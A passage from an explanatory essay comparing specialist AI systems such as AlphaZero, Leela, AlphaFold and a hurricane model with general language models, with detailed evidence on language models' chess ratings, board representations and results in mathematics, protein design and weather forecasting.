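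AlphaZero's developers also gave it the rules of each game, which its search used to work out the position after each move. They trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go.

The network's convolutional filters suit Go, whose rules are the same all over the board and mostly concern neighbouring points. In chess, a queen can cross the board in one move, and a pawn's options depend on how far it has advanced. Silver and colleagues considered the architecture arguably less suited to chess and shogi, but the system using it beat the best programs at both.

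### Learning without the rules

Two years later, DeepMind's MuZero removed the need to give the search the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divided the work between three functions:

- The first converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
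- The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero searches by applying the second function repeatedly, so it can explore continuations without software that knows how the pieces move. Training compares its predictions over five steps with what happened. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, as long as it leads to good predictions of rewards, results and moves. MuZero still had to play real games, which enforced the rules and determined the winner.

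MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%. A version designed to need less practice reached 731% with 200 million frames per game, roughly the amount of play the DQN had on Frostbite. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the number of simulations per search from 800 to 50 and used a different measure of error for rewards and values, but kept the same learning method and basic network design.

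Atari screens are pictures, so this is close to the case of the image classifier and chess. The same kind of convolutional network learned to play Atari games from screen images and chess from board positions.

### Reusing weights from another game

AlphaZero learned each game starting from random weights, but weights trained on a similar game might give a network a head start. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, using Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 games in a common language. Ludii automatically turns each game into input and output grids, so nobody has to design them by hand. The researchers matched grids with the same meaning, such as those showing the first player's pieces, and copied the corresponding weights. Their networks could handle boards of different sizes without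 new weights.

Researchers trained a network for 20 hours on one game, then had it play a second game against a network trained for 20 hours on that game alone. They then gave the transferred network 20 more hours on the second game and repeated the match. The games included Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board; Gomoku and Connect6, which are won by lines of five and six pieces; and Minishogi, which is shogi on a smaller board.

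| First game | Second game | Games won without retraining | Games won after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 19 × 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 11 × 11, aim reversed | 0% | 98% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

Transfer worked best from small boards to large ones. This is partly because games on small boards are quicker, so a network trained on a small board gets through more training in 20 hours than the opponent trained on the large one. Weights transferred between different games usually needed retraining to be useful. Even after retraining on ordinary Hex, networks first trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often played worse than networks trained from scratch.

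The retrained networks had 40 hours of training in total, and their opponents had 20. The high scores therefore show that an existing network can be a useful starting point, but not that 20 hours on another game are better than 20 more hours on the target game. Individual figures are also unreliable. When the researchers repeated some experiments with networks of equal size, the result for transfer from Diagonal Hex to Hex on an 11 × 11 board rose from 6% to 42%, although those networks had already been the same size the first time. The researchers did not test transfer to or from chess.

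### A chess network trained like an image classifier

A chess network can also learn from labelled examples, as an image classifier does. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had a newer version of Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples.

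Their largest network was a transformer with 270 million weights, similar in design to the language models of the time. Given a position, written as 77 characters of standard chess notation, and a possible move, it predicted which of 128 ranges the chance of winning fell into. To play, it rated every legal move and chose the one with the highest rating. It did not search, though its training labels came from Stockfish's searches.

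In fast games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, above a typical grandmaster's there, but against other programs it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs, that people resign lost games which programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When the network was winning easily, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so if its five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%, Stockfish confirmed this and chose among them.

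Its skill also carried over poorly to a small change in the game. In Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order but move almost exactly as usual. The rating of a smaller network with 9 million weights fell from 2054 in normal chess to 1539 in Fischer random. The two ratings come from different pools, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the network depended on familiar kinds of position, much as KataGo did when it misjudged ring-shaped groups in Go.

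### Leela's change of architecture

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero and learns in the same way, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. It first used convolutional networks, but its developers later switched to transformers.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024) explain in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that distant pieces affect each other much more often in chess than in Go, and that convolutional filters need many layers to connect them. A 3 × 3 filter moves information one square per layer, so connecting a bishop in one corner with the opposite corner takes seven layers. Attention can connect any two squares in a single layer.

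*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer made specifically for chess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token, scores moves by pairing a starting square with a destination, and adjusts the attention between squares to suit the position. In one part of the network, this adjustment favoured many kinds of piece movement early in the game and king moves near the end.

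The next table compares three networks that played without search, choosing moves by evaluating the result of each legal one.

| Network | Elo rating | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, chess-specific transformer | 2466 | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, general transformer | 2299 | 427 |
| Leela, older convolutional network | 2168 | 249 |

These networks also differed in their training, so architecture does not explain the whole gap. In a more controlled test on small networks with about 4 million weights, the adjustable attention added 83 rating points compared with a simple way of marking each square's position, enough to score about 62% of the available points in a match between the two.

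With search, the new transformer made Leela more than 100 points stronger than the convolutional network did, and versions of Leela with such transformers won three major computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish. Even without search, one of these networks, BT4, won all five of its games against a person rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Its successor, BT5, has 240 million weights and is a component of QUEEN, a language model built to explain its own play (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026).

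The architecture designed for chess can also be trained to predict the moves people play, rather than the best ones. Monroe and colleagues did this using games from Lichess, with the players' ratings as an extra input. Their model predicted the move correctly 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system, which had more than four times as many weights.

### Which redesign a new game needed

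Moving AlphaZero to another board game required a new interface and new weights, but the learning method and the body of the network stayed the same. Ludii can generate the interface from a description of the game, so an engineer doesn't have to write it. The claim that a new game needs a new architecture is false for these games if it means that the old architecture cannot learn them.

Good evidence supports the weaker claim that a specialised architecture plays better. Leela improved when its developers adapted the network to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues' more general transformer played worse despite using more computation. But specialised designs can also carry over from one game to another. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network built for speed, and Ruoss and colleagues trace that design to a 2018 paper on shogi.

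The evidence comes from games with clear results that a program can practise millions of times at little risk. MuZero was not designed for games with hidden information, such as poker. Engineers also had to set up each new game and start the training, so Lake and colleagues' objection to AlphaGo applies to these programs too.

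## General language models playing chess

AlphaZero and Leela needed a new interface and newly trained weights for each game. A language model might need neither, because its pretraining data probably includes many chess games written as text. If such a model plays well, a network can learn chess without being redesigned.

### Asking for a move in text

Chess has several written notations, and researchers use them to describe a game to a language model. A game record lists the moves in order, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". A second notation, FEN, describes a single position. In FEN, the starting position is

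rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1

Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's, and each 8 stands for a row of eight empty squares. The rest of the string gives the side to move, castling rights and move counts. The model outputs a move, either in the notation of the game record or as a pair of squares such as e2e4.

Given only a game record, a model has to work out where every piece now stands. FEN gives the position directly, but in a form that is awkward for a text model because in the starting position, for example, White's king and the pawn in front of it are nine characters apart.

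The first general language model to play chess well was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI trained to write text and follow instructions and released in September 2023. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave it the moves so far as a game record, under a heading for an imaginary game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, and took its continuation as the next move. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. It also beat Carlini, a casual player, in positions that had never occurred in any game online.

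The model predicted how a game record would continue, which is different from trying to win. When Carlini began a game with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its own king, as people do when they play this opening for fun. He also took puzzle positions from real games and had a program construct very strange but legal games that led to the same positions. The model did only about half as well after the strange games as after the real ones. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites a related finding that language models play substantially better when given the full game record as well as the current position.

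Carlini suggested two explanations. The model might have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and imitated weak play, or the moves might have made its internal representation of the board less accurate.

### Whether the network represents the board

A network with no internal picture of the board could predict common moves, but it would soon make illegal ones in unfamiliar positions. Researchers look for such a picture with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes on a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, and recovered the positions of the pieces with high accuracy.

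In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small transformer of the standard language-model design, with 50 million weights, to predict the next character in 16 million game records from Lichess. It was not given the rules or the board position. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network could not have been reciting games from memory.

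Each of Karvonen's probes covered one square and computed

probabilities for the square = softmax(a × W)

Here a is a list of 512 numbers that describes the network's activity at one layer, and W is a table of weights that the probe learns. Softmax turns the results into probabilities for the 13 possible states of a square: empty, or occupied by one of the twelve kinds of piece. The best probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Probes on a network with random weights reached 74.7%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold the piece that started there.

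A probe can show that a network contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece from the network's activity, without changing the game record. He then checked whether the network's moves would be legal on a board without that piece. The share of legal moves rose from 40.5% before the change to 92% after it, so the network's choice of move depended at least partly on its internal representation of the board.

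He also found a pattern of activity that corresponded to the players' skill, by subtracting the network's average activity in games between weak players from its average in games between strong ones. The network won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% of games that began with 20 random moves. Adding the skill pattern to its activity raised the second figure to 43.2%. This supports Carlini's first explanation, at least for this network, which was still capable of better play after the random moves but predicted the moves of weaker players.

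The internal board has limits. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, trained 24 similar networks and tested them against opponents designed only to provoke illegal moves. The most direct opponent always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded at least 97% of the time against the 12 networks trained on randomly generated games. Like KataGo at Go, these networks had a weakness that only an unusual opponent would expose.

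Another attacker chose the moves that most increased the probe's errors. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have caused it to make many illegal moves, but on the same 12 networks they caused fewer than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board read by the probe has no causal role. This may not contradict Karvonen's results, because Balogh and Jelasity's probes used the last layer, whereas the board in Karvonen's networks was clearest in earlier layers. A network may use the board to choose a move and then keep only a partial trace of it in the last layer.

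### Results from 2023 to 2026

For two years after the release of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, newer and generally more capable models often played chess worse than it did. GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves, although OpenAI had included a collection of chess games in its training data.

In August 2025 Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The Spectator reported that the openings often made sense but that serious errors followed. It still considered the games a huge step forward from a couple of years before.

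*ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2025) ran a more systematic test, with 13 language models and more than 800 games. It also included Maia-1100, a small chess network that imitates amateur players and is about as strong as an average Lichess player, and a program that picks legal moves at random. No language model beat Maia-1100. Several ranked below the random player, mainly because they lost games by making illegal moves or answering in the wrong format, even though most models received a list of the legal moves.

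The best models had more difficulty finding good moves than knowing the rules. When asked to name the piece on a square and list its legal moves, o3 was about 98.5% accurate. But it solved only 55.6% of chess puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia-1100, and no other language model solved more than 15%. Later that year, Epoch AI (2025) tested models on positions with a single best move, and the leading models all found it less than 40% of the time.

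Models improved sharply in 2026. One person maintains a public list of ratings for language models, and by mid-November 2026 it showed the following. (The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how long a model works on a move.)

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
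| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 | 100% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
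| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The project has little money for games against expensive models, so the intervals are wide. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance, and Claude Fable 5.2 might be as strong as GPT-6 Astra. But the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 615 points above Maia-1100, so it would score about 97% in a match between them. The list gives it an estimated rating of about 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, which is the level of a strong club player.

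General ability does not predict these ratings well. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, plays far worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, which is still the best model on the list that does not reason before answering. Some models play much better with more reasoning time. With the same weights, Gemini 3 Flash has a rating of 328 at its minimal reasoning setting, 649 at low and 1866 at medium, so a model's chess strength depends on how it is run as well as on its weights.

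### Why one model can have ratings a thousand points apart

In July 2026 another test, *ChessBench* (2026), rated Gemini 3.1 Pro highest among the models it tested, at 1149, more than 1,000 points below its rating on the public list. Ratings from other tests also differ. *LLM Chess* (2025), which lets models ask for the legal moves, estimated the rating of o3 at a low reasoning setting by playing it against an engine of adjustable strength. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen also rated two general models when they tested QUEEN, their chess-playing language model.

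| Player | Public list | Liu and colleagues | Bhaskar and colleagues | *ChessBench* | *LLM Chess* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 400 | 1524 | – | – | – |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | 2220 | – | – | – |
| o3 | 1334 | 1948 | – | – | 758 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | – | 2071 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | – | 2201 | 1149 | – |

The two tests' ratings differ partly because their scales have different starting points. The public list fixes its scale with engines that have played thousands of games on Lichess. Liu and colleagues started every player at 1500 and let the ratings change from there, so a program that moves at random ended up at 1524. Only differences between ratings matter within a scale, and the two tests agree closely on these. One puts o3 294 points below Maia-1100 and the other puts it 272 points below, which gives o3 an expected score of about 16% or 17% against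 Maia-1100.

The tests also give models different information. On the public list, a model receives the position in FEN and as a text diagram, the full move record, and its own earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues usually gave the position, the last ten moves and the legal moves. It is unclear what ChessBench provides, but it must be harder to use, because only 8% of Claude Opus's moves there were legal without help. On the public list, every version of Claude Opus makes between 85% and 99% legal moves at the first attempt. Even when given the legal moves, Claude Opus reached only 73% on ChessBench, so some of the failures probably came from the format of its answers.

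The rule on illegal moves can considerably change a model's results. Suppose that 99% of a model's moves are legal and that a game lasts 40 moves. If one illegal move loses the game, the model loses 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% of its games through illegal moves. If it takes two illegal moves to lose, the figure is 6%. The public list allows a retry after an illegal move, while ChessBench apparently counts the game as lost.

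However, this rule alone cannot account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rating. ChessBench reports a "coherence" score, which is the share of moves that were legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini scored 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained one. Losing 19% of games this way would lower a player's rating by about 70 points against equal opponents. The drop would be larger against much weaker opponents, because a player who wins all the rest still scores only 81% and so cannot be rated more than about 250 points above them. The rest of the gap probably comes from the way ChessBench presents the game, its choice of opponents and its rating scale.

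The blogger jonathan (2026) published Claude's summary of the ChessBench results in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. The summary attributes the low ratings to the models' failure to keep track of the board, and a longer version calls this failure "architectural, not a lack of data". The explanation for the low ratings is true of many models, including GPT-4, but the claim about architecture is wrong. Karvonen's network, an ordinary transformer with 50 million weights, made 99.8% legal moves from the game record alone. The leading models of late 2026 make legal moves about as often on the public list.

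### Training language models for chess

Developers can also train a language model specifically for chess without changing its architecture. Transformers trained only on chess data can become strong, as did the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues also cite Schultz and colleagues (2025), who used search to train a transformer to evaluate moves. But Bhaskar and colleagues describe adapting an existing general language model as much harder, and say that earlier attempts, including one by Hwang and colleagues (2025), reached only modest strength.

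Liu and colleagues attempted it with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that played worse than the random player. They first fine-tuned it on discussions of chess, and then on reasoning and moves from the games that language models had played in their own test. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with Stockfish's evaluation of each move as the reward. The method they used, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers:

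advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the average, more likely and the others less likely. For example, if four proposed moves earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, so only the fourth move becomes more likely.

| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
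|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with legal moves listed | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| One of the three best moves, with legal moves listed | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Legal moves, without the list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |

On this scale, the finished model scored 252 points above the random player and 444 below Maia-1100, and it solved 10.5% of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues accept that the model may still depend on memorisation, because it played badly without the list of legal moves.

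Another small model, C1-4B, was trained specifically to reason about chess, but it lost all 32 games when Bhaskar and colleagues tested it against eight engines. Small general models therefore do not become strong players easily, even with dedicated training. Small transformers that learn only chess can become strong, so the difficulty probably lies in the starting weights, the amount of chess data and the need to express each decision in words, rather than in the transformer architecture.

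### Whether chess training improves other skills

Chess lessons seem to do little or nothing for people's mathematics, but Liu and colleagues found that chess training improved Qwen3-8B's performance on AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench. The model's performance on other tests stayed about the same, so learning chess did not make it forget old skills.

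This does not show that chess itself was responsible. The second stage of fine-tuning used reasoning from games between language models, many of them much stronger than Qwen3-8B. Training on those examples may have improved the model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on any task with checkable answers might also have made its reasoning more careful. A chess trial without an active control group raises the same doubts. To remove them, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model in the same way on another subject and compare the two.

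Two further results come closer to isolating the effect of chess. Fine-tuning the model on chess led it to gain significantly more on ZebraLogic during later reinforcement learning, and including some chess data in the reinforcement learning improved its programming score. Such transfer is more plausible in a language model than in a child who takes 30 hours of chess lessons. The model writes out its reasoning in the same medium for chess, logic and code, so a habit such as checking each possibility in turn could help with all three.

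### Joining a chess network to a language model

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues released in October 2026, changes the architecture by combining a strong chess network, Leela's BT5, with SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with about 3 billion weights and almost no training in chess. Strong chess networks give no reasons for their moves, while language models can give reasons but often choose poor moves.

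The two networks communicate through cross-attention, which lets each token of the text draw on Leela's representation of the 64 squares as well as on other tokens. The designers inserted 16 new blocks into the language model, one before every second layer for most of its depth, and connected each to a different stage of Leela's processing. Each block changes the language model's activity h as follows:

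new h = h + tanh(α) × attention(h, e)

Here e is Leela's activity at the matching stage, and α is a number that starts at zero and is adjusted during training. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new blocks have no effect at first. As α moves away from zero, information from Leela gradually enters the language model without disrupting what it already does.

Training had three parts. In the first, Bhaskar and colleagues left the weights of both networks unchanged and trained only the new blocks and some new symbols for squares and pieces. The model learned to answer questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about where the pieces stood and how they could move, and later ones were about the position after up to eight moves. Each stage included some questions from earlier stages to prevent forgetting. By the end, the model was 96% accurate on the hardest kind of question and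 about 99% or better on the others.

The second part taught the model to explain its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote analyses of 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the roughly 8,600 that recommended a legal and reasonable move. After fine-tuning on these analyses, the model had a rating of 1782.

The third part adapted AlphaZero's idea of learning from search. In each of seven rounds, the model went through these steps for a large number of positions:

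1. It proposed three promising moves and wrote an analysis of the position after each one.
2. If one of these analyses contained a serious mistake, the process moved to that position and began again there.
3. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, including why the best move was better than the others.
4. If the new explanation recommended a better line of play than the old one, it became a training example.

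Stockfish evaluated the moves throughout and supplied a good one when all three of the model's proposals were bad, so the model did not improve entirely on its own.

| | Before the rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN's rating | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |
| Version without GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 | – | – | – | – |

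Each rating comes from only 32 games, which may explain the dip in the fifth round. The version in the second row learned to explain moves from templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. It started higher and improved similarly, so QUEEN's strength did not depend on copying a leading language model.

QUEEN's Lichess rating of 2697 was close to the median grandmaster's 2730. It also avoided mistakes on the first move of 91.6% of tactical puzzles, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its explanations were less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol rated their use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral judge of its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board.

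### What the 514 rating means

QUEEN's language model rated 514 Elo without Leela, which should be compared with the complete model's 1782 at the same stage of training. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the version without Leela separately, describing the board in words instead, and stopped before the seven rounds of improvement. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) compares the 514 with the finished model's 2697, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not remove Leela from the finished model.

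| Version, before the seven rounds | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela | 514 (lost every game) | 9.7% |
| With Leela, but without the question-and-answer training | 514 (lost every game) | 1.3% |

Every model that lost all 32 games received the same Elo rating of 514, including C1-4B, which avoided a mistake on the first move of 43.2% of the puzzles. This rating is not a measurement in the usual sense, because the Elo formula turns a score into a rating difference, and a score of zero gives a difference of minus infinity.

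The third row of the table shows that with Leela attached, but without the training that taught the language model to interpret Leela's activity, the system did at least as badly as in the second row. So QUEEN does not simply pass on Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it disagreed with Leela 53.8% of the time. The comparison does not show how much the version without Leela would have improved over the seven rounds.

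### What the redesign gained

In the same test, QUEEN finished 496 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and 626 above GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to score about 95% and 97% against them. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that it has about a thousandth as many weights as the leading models, so its specialised architecture made it very strong for its size. It is also much cheaper to run, since a single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

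General models reached about 2000 to 2200 on the public list without any such change. They used the same weights with which they write code and answer medical questions, and played through an interface that chess players had developed for themselves. This refutes the claim that a new task such as chess needs a new architecture, even for networks not designed with chess in mind.

QUEEN is also a poor example of a model redesigned to play chess. Novaknown gives Leela's rating in the test as 2987, so attaching a language model to it lowered the rating by 290 points. Bhaskar and colleagues accepted the lower rating because they wanted explanations, which Leela could not have produced without substantial changes to its architecture and training. They expect the same method to work in other fields, such as robotics. However, it requires an expert network for each field, whereas a general model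 needs only a way to describe the task in text.

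## Specialist and general systems compared in use

General models now play respectable chess, but the best chess engines are still far stronger. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to keep a similar lead in other fields. They compare AI systems to species and companies, which tend to lose to rivals better suited to a particular niche. They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods based on expert knowledge. In their view, future engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

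They qualify their prediction by allowing that a general system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Since many general networks divide their work to some extent, almost any success by a general model could be attributed to specialisation. The prediction can be tested only if "specialist" means a system built or trained for one field and "generalist" means one set of weights trained for many.

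### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school pupils attempt six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

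A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. The results do not clearly show that general systems outperform specialised ones, because the problems were different, the field had advanced for a year, and Google had prepared Gemini with worked solutions and general hints. A specialised system from the company Harmonic also solved five of the six problems in 2025. AlphaProof was not a pure specialist either, since it combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method.

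By autumn 2026 general models were doing mathematical research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model that also writes software and fills in tax forms scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which a single unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

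On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) explains that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results also count against an argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make about language models. They hold that errors build up as a model writes, so that

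probability that the whole text is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. With an error rate of 0.1%, a proof of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that one error ruins everything and that the model never notices it. A model that checks its work can go back and repair a faulty step, or abandon an attempt and start again.

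General models now do mathematics at the highest level. A model of equal cost trained only on mathematics might do better, but it might also lose the benefit of training on other subjects. Practice at writing code, for example, may help with formal proofs.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it can do. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its second version won an international prediction contest in 2020 with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 was considered close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

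Much of AlphaFold's design is specific to proteins. It first searches databases for related proteins from other species. If two positions in the amino acid chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network records these clues in a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and improves the table using a rule from geometry. For example, if A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 units apart. A final stage places each amino acid in three-dimensional space. Much of this processing relies on attention, as in a transformer, but the arrangement is designed for molecules.

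OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can do a related job. Given a target molecule, they used reasoning and code to design new proteins that should attach to it. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a summary by UA.News (2026). This rate is useful because a laboratory can test many candidates. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, at least one in a batch of 20 would work about 90% of the time.

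Specialised models helped GPT-6.2 to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. Design is also a different task from predicting a known protein's shape, so the result does not show that GPT-6.2 could replace AlphaFold. A closer comparison is AlphaProteo, a specialised design system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. Between 9% and 88% of its designs bound, depending on the target, and GPT-6.2's rate is near the bottom of that range. The two systems had different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the general model outperforms specialised ones.

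### Weather

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a specialist system trained on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools.

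In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The comparison covers few storms because the season was not over, so the exact margin could change.

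The model was compared with other forecasting models and human experts, but not with a general language model, so the results show how good a specialist can be without directly testing whether a generalist could match it. A language model would struggle to compete by writing out a forecast itself, because a forecast contains so many numbers. A global map with a point every quarter of a degree has 1,440 × 721, or about one million, points. With 80 quantities at each point, such as wind and temperature at different heights, one map contains about 83 million numbers. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps needs 60 maps, and 50 alternative scenarios need 3,000 maps, or about 250 billion numbers. If a language model wrote each number as one token at $10 per million tokens, the 50-scenario forecast would cost about $2.5 million. A specialised network produces a whole map at once and can repeat the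 forecast several times a day.

### What separates these fields

| Field | Form of the data | How to check an answer | Computing that one answer can justify | Stronger systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Words and symbols | By reading the proof or with a proof checker | A great deal | General models |
| Protein design | Sequences of letters, but also three-dimensional shapes | In a laboratory, slowly | A moderate amount, because there are many candidates | Probably specialists, which general models also use |
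| Hurricane forecasts | Huge grids of numbers | By waiting a few days | Little per number | Specialists |
| Chess | Short strings of text | By playing on or asking an engine | Very little per position | Specialists |

Language models start with an advantage in fields where people have already written down much of what they know. Mathematics is a nearly perfect example, whereas most of the useful information about weather is in measurements that nobody has put into words.

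When answers can be checked, a developer can reward correct work during training and discard bad answers afterwards. This helps specialist systems just as much as general ones. Weather forecasts, for example, are easy to check once the weather arrives, and DeepMind's model learned from decades of past weather. Checkability therefore has more effect on how well a system can learn than on whether a specialist or a general system will do better.

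The amount of computation each answer requires explains more of the pattern. Chess has checkable answers and a convenient written notation, yet specialists still win easily, largely because a small network can evaluate thousands of positions in the time a language model needs to write a sentence. Speed matters less for an open mathematical problem, because one correct proof is valuable even if it takes hours of computing. Specialists should keep their lead longest where users need a vast number of predictions that each take little computation, and general models should do best where a few difficult answers justify a lot of it.

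### Specialists as tools

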